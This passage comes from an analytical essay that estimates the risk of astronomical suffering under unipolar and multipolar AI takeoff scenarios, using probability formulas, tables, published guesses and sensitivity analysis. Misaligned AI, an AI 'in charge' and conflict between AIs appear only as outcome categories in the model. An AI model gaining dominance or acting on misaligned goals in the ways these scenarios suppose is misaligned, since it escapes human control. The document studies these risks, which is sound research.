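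A policy that moved ten percentage points of probability from multipolar to unipolar outcomes would lower the total to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%, a reduction of 0.2 points. Research that halved the multipolar risk, perhaps by making AIs better at bargaining, would lower the total to 1.25%, a reduction of 0.75 points. A policy that changed only polarity would have to move 37.5 points of probability to achieve the same reduction.

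Swapping the two conditional risks makes the unipolar outcome the more dangerous one. The total is still 2%, but moving ten percentage points of probability to the unipolar outcome now raises it to 2.2%. Halving the multipolar risk instead still lowers the total, but by only 0.25 percentage points.

In general, moving a share *d* of the probability to unipolar saves

*d* × (risk if multipolar − risk if unipolar).

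The current odds don't appear in this expression, so they have no effect on which outcome is preferable. They do affect how much good it does to make each outcome safer, as the table shows for conditional risks of 1% and 3%:

| P(unipolar) | Total risk | Saved by moving ten points to unipolar | Saved by halving the unipolar risk | Saved by halving the multipolar risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
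| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1.5% | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

So someone who becomes convinced that one AI will dominate has a reason to work on the goals of a single AI instead of on bargaining between several, though she has learnt nothing about whether to welcome that outcome. If the chance of a unipolar outcome is above 75%, working on a single AI's goals is the better use of her time, even though a multipolar outcome would be three times as dangerous.

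Costs could change the ranking. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a policy that shifts their probabilities by ten percentage points is better value than research that halves the multipolar risk, provided the policy costs less than about a quarter as much.

### Weighting by severity

S-risks can differ enormously in size, and the basic formula counts them all alike. Multiplying each conditional risk by the average severity of the s-risks it covers turns the total into expected suffering:

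expected suffering = P(unipolar) × risk if unipolar × severity + P(multipolar) × risk if multipolar × severity.

Comparing expected suffering instead of the probability of an s-risk can change the result. In the earlier near-miss example, an s-risk was more than six times as likely with ten independent AIs as with one. But near misses controlled the same average share of resources in both cases, so if suffering is proportional to resources, expected suffering is also the same.

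In the example where the risk is 1% given a unipolar outcome and 3% given a multipolar one, the multipolar outcome is worse unless unipolar s-risks are on average more than three times as severe. If they are five times as severe, shifting ten percentage points of probability from multipolar to unipolar outcomes increases expected suffering by 5%.

Rare but extreme outcomes can outweigh all others in the estimate. A 0.01% chance of an s-risk with a severity of 1,000 contributes ten times as much expected suffering as a 1% chance of one with a severity of 1. DiGiovanni says most work on s-risks is based on a version of this idea, that turning a worst-case future into a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than turning a typical future into one with no suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group in this field, lists as an open question how far the worst outcomes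 dominate the total.

Severity weights also involve a moral judgement. On some views, certain forms of extreme suffering are worse than any amount of mild pain. No finite weights can represent this, so someone who holds such a view would first compare the outcomes by how much extreme suffering each is likely to involve, and consider milder suffering only to break a tie.

### Side effects of trying to change polarity

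So far, the calculation has assumed that a policy can move probability from one outcome to the other without changing either conditional risk. Real policies would probably change these risks too.

In a hypothetical case, a government merges the leading AI projects, which raises the chance of a unipolar outcome from 50% to 60% but removes outside checks on whoever controls the combined project. If losing those checks raises the risk of astronomical suffering given a unipolar outcome from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk rises from 2% to 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.1%. The merger increases the total risk whenever the risk given a unipolar outcome ends up above about 1.33%.

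The merger could also make the remaining multipolar outcomes worse, because a rival state might treat it as a bid for dominance. If no project then became dominant, the survivors would have more reason to threaten each other. An increase in the multipolar risk from 3% to 3.5% would cancel the benefit. The opposite policy of supporting more AI projects has the same problem, since it might prevent any one of them from dominating but could also intensify the race.

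People who disagree about polarity may also waste effort by working against each other. DiGiovanni makes this point about groups that lobby governments for and against settling space, since much of their work cancels out. Similarly, a campaign for one strong international project and a campaign for many independent ones could spend a lot of money without changing the odds of either outcome. Both groups might do better by making each outcome safer, which helps whichever group is right about the odds.

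### Published guesses

Few people have put a number on s-risks, and those who discuss their likelihood attach strong caveats. In *S-risks*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, but says the answer depends largely on the definition. It also thinks the future may well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, because there may be so many more individuals. A large and mostly happy civilisation could therefore count as an s-risk, if the term is defined by amount of suffering, without being worse than extinction. Anyone who fills in the formula has to decide whether to include such futures or only those worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours also cautions that the probability of s-risks is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work on them.

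DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. There is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But as technology advances, a powerful agent could cause more suffering if it had some incentive to, even if it didn't want suffering for its own sake.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of astronomical suffering is too high to ignore, though nobody can calculate it precisely. Its main argument is that such suffering could arise in many independent ways. If ten independent routes each have a 0.1% probability, the chance of at least one is about 1%. But if all ten depend on the same condition and occur together or not at all, the chance stays at 0.1%. Most of the AI routes do share a condition, which is that digital minds can suffer. The Center answers that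 even if they can't, other dangers would remain, such as factory farming on a cosmic scale.

Participants in online discussions have offered rougher numbers. One guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes, so a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe would imply a 0.1% chance of an s-risk. Another made what they called a wild guess that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff. This person worried less about unipolar takeoffs because a conflict needs two sides, but was unsure about that too. In the formula, the guess means that the risk is 10% given a multipolar takeoff and near zero given a unipolar one. Combined with Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50–90% chance of a unipolar takeoff, it gives a total risk of 1–5%.

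The closest published figures to a pair of conditional risks are about tyranny. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He repeated the figure on the website Econlib (2008) but warned of the "complexity and guesswork" involved. Caplan raised the estimate to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. If these were the only two possibilities, the three figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single country, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% is roughly 5%.

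Taken at face value, Caplan's numbers make one world government 250 times as dangerous as today's many states. But they cover only the risk of a world totalitarian government, which has to be a world government, so the comparison omits almost everything that could go wrong among several powers. A world totalitarian government would also not be an s-risk unless its harm reached a cosmic scale. Caplan's warning still matters for attempts to change polarity, because people who set up a world government to deal with global catastrophes could prepare the way for a tyranny worse than the catastrophes.

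Estimates of other dangers from AI have similar weaknesses. AI Impacts, a research project that collected such estimates, notes that many of the forecasters expressed Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty too deep for a reliable probability, and that some said their estimate varied from day to day. Michael Aird, who compiled the database behind much of this collection, warns that many of the forecasters had probably seen each other's figures. A dozen similar estimates may therefore contain little more information than one. Aird also warns that it is often unclear exactly what the forecasters were estimating.

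### The case for a formal model

In section 2.1 of a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton considers what would improve on such guesses. At first sight, he finds a unipolar outcome preferable, because a dominant power has nobody left to fight. This reasoning doesn't cover a war fought to achieve dominance. Because the agenda is about failures of cooperation, his judgement also leaves out cruel rulers and most cases of an AI with the wrong goals.

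Clifton doubts that the matter is so simple even for conflict, because scholars of international relations have long debated which distribution of power is safest. In 1964, Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers are more stable than several, while Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued for several. Clifton therefore asks how likely the various distributions are, how safe they are relative to each other, and whether policy could make the safer ones more likely without severe downsides such as an arms race. These questions correspond to the formula's odds, its conditional risks, and the number of points that a policy could move after subtracting its side effects.

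People building a formal model would have to state each of these quantities separately. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that researchers should describe uncertainty with probability distributions when it is large and the stakes are high. It builds on a 2022 paper in which Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for existential risk from AI into a series of claims, each with its own probability.

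Critics can then say which step they reject, whereas in an ordinary essay their disagreement can easily look like a general difference between optimists and pessimists. For example, several people who discussed the model wanted to split its claim about alignment in two, because the chance that developers build a misaligned AI differs from the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also thought the model should show how detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy an AI.

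### What a useful model would need

Two categories of outcome are too few. The following invented figures divide each into three types, and still give a unipolar risk of 1%, a multipolar risk of 3% and a total of 2%:

| Outcome | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority bound by law | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| One ruler | 10% | 3% | 0.30% |
| One AI in charge | 20% | 0.9% | 0.18% |
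| Several powers with binding deals | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Several powers in open competition | 20% | 3% | 0.60% |
| Hostile rivals | 10% | 8% | 0.80% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from hostile rivals to a lawful authority lowers the total by 0.79 points, while moving ten from powers with binding deals to one ruler raises it by 0.25 points. Both changes make a unipolar outcome ten points more likely, so a policy's effect on polarity is a poor guide to its effect on the risk.

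Researchers could estimate such figures, instead of inventing them, by simulating many takeoffs. Each run would begin with a takeoff speed and a lag, and the Lag-Attack-Defense model would help determine who survives. The program would then give each survivor goals, aligned or not, work out whether the survivors trade, compete or fight, and record any suffering that results. The share of unipolar runs that end in astronomical suffering would be the estimate of the unipolar conditional risk, and likewise for multipolar runs.

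Existing work supplies parts of this program:

| Component | Existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Several types of outcome | Pavel and colleagues; *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Any measure of suffering |
| Lag | Epoch AI; Davidson and Houlden | Gaps between developers after AI takes over most research |
| Offence and defence | *The Polarity Problem* | Human governments, repeated attacks |
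| Bargaining failure | Fearon; Powell; Stastny and colleagues | How often a failed bargain harms sentient beings |
| Alignment | Armstrong and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh | Near misses, as distinct from other failures |
| Correlations | *The Polarity Problem* on attacks against similar rivals | Measurements of how similar the failures of different AIs would be |

Combining the parts would be harder than it looks from the table, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner of the race matters, while the bargaining models require at least two survivors.

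Correlations can make polarity look important when it isn't. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* lists the speed of takeoff among the factors that determine which policies make sense. That speed could affect both polarity and s-risk. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. A fast one has an 80% chance of a unipolar outcome and, because developers have little time to test their AIs, a 1.6% s-risk. A slow one has a 20% chance of a unipolar outcome and a 0.4% s-risk. At either speed, the risk is the same however many powers survive.

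In this example, the conditional risk is 1.36% for unipolar outcomes and 0.64% for multipolar ones, because most unipolar outcomes follow fast takeoffs. Slowing the takeoff would greatly reduce the risk, but changing the polarity would not affect it. Someone who put these figures into the formula would wrongly conclude that making a multipolar outcome more likely reduces the risk. For decisions, the conditional risks have to be estimates of what would happen if a policy changed only the polarity.

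### Invented inputs and missing scenarios

The most obvious objection is that a detailed model can't give a reliable answer if its inputs are invented. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of research on existential hazards, describes attempts to quantify these hazards as speculative and dependent on new and creative methods. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but nobody can do this for an event that has never occurred and might occur only once.

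Debate among forecasters may not help much either. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, cites a tournament in which experts and successful general forecasters spent months discussing the probability of human extinction. Their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge. Extinction is also much easier to define than astronomical suffering.

A model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of. A century ago, nobody could have listed the dangers of nuclear weapons, and the Center for Reducing Suffering expects future technologies to open routes to suffering that nobody can foresee now. A modeller could add a term for these unknown routes, but would have to guess its size and how it depends on polarity. If unknown routes added two points to the risk in both kinds of outcome, the total in the basic example would double from 2% to 4%, but moving ten points of probability between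 the outcomes would still change it by 0.2 points. If they added two points only to the risk in unipolar outcomes, moving ten points would not change the total, because both conditional risks would be 3%.

Even if the scenarios are right, the estimate can seem more precise than it is. A total of 2.07% looks like a measurement, and readers may remember the number and forget the guesses behind it. However, some decisions require only a ranking. To decide which outcome to favour, we only need to know which conditional risk is higher after weighting by severity, and a model might show this even if neither of its estimates is accurate.

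Deep uncertainty about long-run effects, which philosophers call cluelessness, is harder to answer. An action's distant consequences may depend so heavily on unpredictable events that nobody can tell whether it does good or harm overall. Tomasik has given only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AGI. If someone who has studied the subject for years is so unsure about the effect of human control, a confident view about polarity needs strong arguments.

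DiGiovanni replies that an action's effects may become more predictable if the world enters a persistent state, as it might after a takeoff. A forecaster would then need to know which actions make each state more likely and how dangerous each state is, but would not have to predict every later event. Judging how dangerous each state is remains very difficult.

Other researchers prefer methods that rely less on probabilities. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning, in which analysts describe a wide range of futures and look for strategies that work in many of them. *Risk factors for s-risks* considers conditions that make suffering more likely or more severe in general. Inadequate government, for instance, can make the response to a disaster much worse, even if it doesn't cause the disaster. Both approaches still require weighing dangers against each other. A strategy that helps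 in nine scenarios and does terrible harm in the tenth may be a bad one, depending on how likely the tenth is.

### Sensitivity and the value of information

Sensitivity analysis deals with invented inputs by changing them one at a time to see which affect the answer. In the basic example, let the odds of a unipolar outcome vary from 20% to 80%, and let each conditional risk be up to ten times lower or higher than the original guess:

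| Input | Range | Range of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| P(unipolar) | 20% to 80% | 2.6% to 1.4% |
| Risk if unipolar | 0.1% to 10% | 1.55% to 6.5% |
| Risk if multipolar | 0.3% to 30% | 0.65% to 15.5% |

Even a large change in the probability of a unipolar outcome less than doubles the total risk, while varying the estimated risk of a multipolar outcome changes the total more than twentyfold. Forecasters have put much more work into predicting how many powers will survive than into estimating how dangerous each outcome would be.

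The same ranges are too wide to justify much confidence in a threefold difference. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, there is only about a 71% chance that the multipolar risk is higher. A policy that made a unipolar outcome more likely would then lower the risk on average, but it would have about a 29% chance of raising it.

The value of information measures how much someone would gain by learning the answer before acting. Assume a 70% chance that the conditional risks are 1% for unipolar and 3% for multipolar, and a 30% chance that they are the other way round. The odds of the two outcomes are equal, and there is enough money for only one measure. The table gives the change in total risk in percentage points:

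| Choice | If multipolar is worse (70%) | If unipolar is worse (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ten points to unipolar | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Cut the multipolar risk by a tenth | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Find out first, then choose the better measure | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.155 |

Without further information, cutting the multipolar risk is the better choice because it helps in both cases, even though moving ten points would probably save more. Finding out which case holds before choosing improves the average by another 0.035 points. Research that could settle the question is therefore worth funding if it costs less than other ways of achieving the same reduction and finishes while there is still time to act.

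Learning which outcome is worse has value only because it might change the choice. If the same money could cut the multipolar risk by a fifth, the reduction would be 0.30 or 0.10 points, more than moving ten points would achieve in either case. The research would then make no difference to the decision between these two measures, and its funding would do more good if spent on making bargaining between AIs safer.
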